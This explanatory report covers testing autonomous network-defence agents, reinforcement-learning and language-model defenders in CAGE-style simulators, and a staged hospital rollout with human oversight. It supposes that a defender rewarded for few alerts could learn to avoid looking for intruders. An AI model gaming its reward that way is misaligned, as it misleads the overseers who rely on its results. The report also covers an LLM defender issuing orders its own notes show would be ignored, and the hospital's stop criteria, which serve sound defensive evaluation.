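An unfamiliar attacker can reduce a defender's performance as much as an unfamiliar network can. King and colleagues slowed down the attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 by making them do nothing half the time. The contest's winner did up to 1,982% worse against the slowed attackers, even though they should have been easier to defend against. It classifies the attacker to choose between two specialist policies, and it chose the wrong policy. King and colleagues' own defender did better against one slowed attacker and about as well as before against the other.

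The damage-focused attacker in the audit used the same actions as the standard one, but it moved faster towards full control, returned more often to machines it already held, and spent nearly all its remaining moves on damage. These changes increased both defenders' losses about sixfold. By contrast, when Singh and colleagues tried a stealthier attacker, H-MARL Expert lost fewer points than usual because the attacker spent so long scanning. Testing a defender against one new attacker is therefore a poor way to judge how well it copes with others.

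### Language models as defenders

A language model can defend a simulated network without reinforcement learning, by reading a description of the situation and choosing an action. Rice and colleagues examined one such defender, built by Castro and colleagues (2025). Its instructions left out the option to wait so that it would stay active. Of 499 decisions in one run, 101 fell into a group in which the model typically noted that it was still setting up a decoy and ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator discards any order sent to a busy agent, so many of these decisions probably had no effect.

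The model's written reasons made this problem easier to find than KEEP's numbers would have. But the comparison with a retrained version of KEEP used only two runs against each of five attackers. If the scores varied as much as KEEP's do against the standard attacker, an average over two runs would have a standard error of about 45 points, which is too imprecise to rank the defenders unless their scores differ greatly.

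### Why the hospital can't train it on the live network

A learned defender could in principle keep learning after the hospital installs it, but the first difficulty is the number of mistakes it would make. A comment in KEEP's training program suggests that it stops improving after about 50,000 runs, or 25 million steps. At one step a minute, that many steps would take about 48 years, and the early policies would wipe machines almost at random.

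The hospital also wouldn't know what reward to give. A simulator records which machines the intruder controls, but on a real network the SOC is still trying to find that out. If the hospital rewarded the defender for days with few alerts, it might teach the defender to avoid looking for intruders. An intruder could also influence what the defender learns by staging harmless activity.

A safer arrangement is to use live records to improve the simulator and retrain the defender there. Singh and colleagues found that 5 to 10 further rounds of training were enough to adapt their investigation policy to a different simulated attacker. The hospital would then test each new version before installing it, and the installed version would not change between updates.

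### Tests before and during the rollout

The hospital should put its existing playbooks through the same tests, because a learned defender that can't beat them isn't worth the risk. The stopping points below are illustrative and don't come from a published standard.

| Test | Main measure | Stop the rollout if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past incidents | Incidents missed, and time to the first correct action | It misses an incident that the playbooks caught |
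| Run a loud and a quiet intrusion together | Time to find the quiet one | The median time is more than twice as long as without the loud one |
| Inject false alarms | Wrongful containments per 1,000 machines | It contains more than 5 before asking a person |
| Cut communications | Orders lost without an error, and time to release a machine | Any order vanishes, or a release takes more than 30 minutes |
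| Recommend without acting | Share of recommended containments that are wrong | More than 1 in 10 is wrong |
| Act with limited authority | Wrongful containments per 1,000 machines a week | There is more than 1, or any action exceeds its cap |

The hospital should test the defender by replaying recorded incidents that played no part in training. A recorded intruder can't react, so once the defender isolates a machine that the intruder went on to use, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Replay therefore tests the defender's first decisions better than its later ones. The number of incidents also limits what the test can show. A defender that misses 10% of incidents has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 incidents in a test.

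On a test network, one intruder could try passwords on hundreds of machines while another uses a stolen account to copy files slowly from a server at a different site. The hospital should run the file copying alone, then both intrusions together, perhaps 20 times each with different random draws. Some runs should include an attacker who focuses on causing damage. If the file copying raises no alerts, the result will depend mainly on the inspection floor.

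**False alarms.** Testers could recreate the faulty signature that matches 2,000 laptops, or stage a legitimate upgrade that looks like an intrusion. The limit of 5 per 1,000 machines corresponds to the hospital group's cap of 50 laptops. KEEP would fail badly on its simulator results. Its 42 wrongful restores per run, on a network that never has more than 112 defended machines, amount to at least 370 per 1,000. (The simulated attacker never gives up and KEEP may restore a machine more than once, so the rate on a real network could be much lower.)

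To test how the defender handles lost communications, testers should cut the links between sites, then the defender's link to the analysts, and then its link to any outside supplier. Every order should end up completed, refused or visibly waiting. An analyst should also try to override the defender while it is busy, since that is when the CAGE simulator lost most of the supervisor's orders.

In the recommendation-only stage, the defender reads live data and recommends actions but can't take them. As with the sample of approval requests, analysts should judge each case before they see the defender's recommendation. They should also check a sample of the machines it left alone, because otherwise a defender that recommends almost nothing will pass. Since its recommendations don't change anything on the network, the defender may keep recommending isolating the same machine. Those repeats should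 count as one recommendation.

The hospital can expand the defender's authority in stages, starting with deleting phishing emails, then blocking single connections, then isolating laptops at one site. Success with one type of action is weak evidence that the defender will handle the next type well. The hospital needs 29 correct isolations in a row to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in ten is wrong. At ten laptop isolations a day, that takes three days, although the hospital should wait longer to cover weekends and month-end work. At one server isolation a month, it would take almost two and a half years, so people should probably keep control of rare and disruptive actions.

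If the defender reaches a stopping point, the hospital should go back to letting it only make recommendations while staff find the cause. A retrained version should repeat all the tests from the start, because it may be much worse than the one it replaces.
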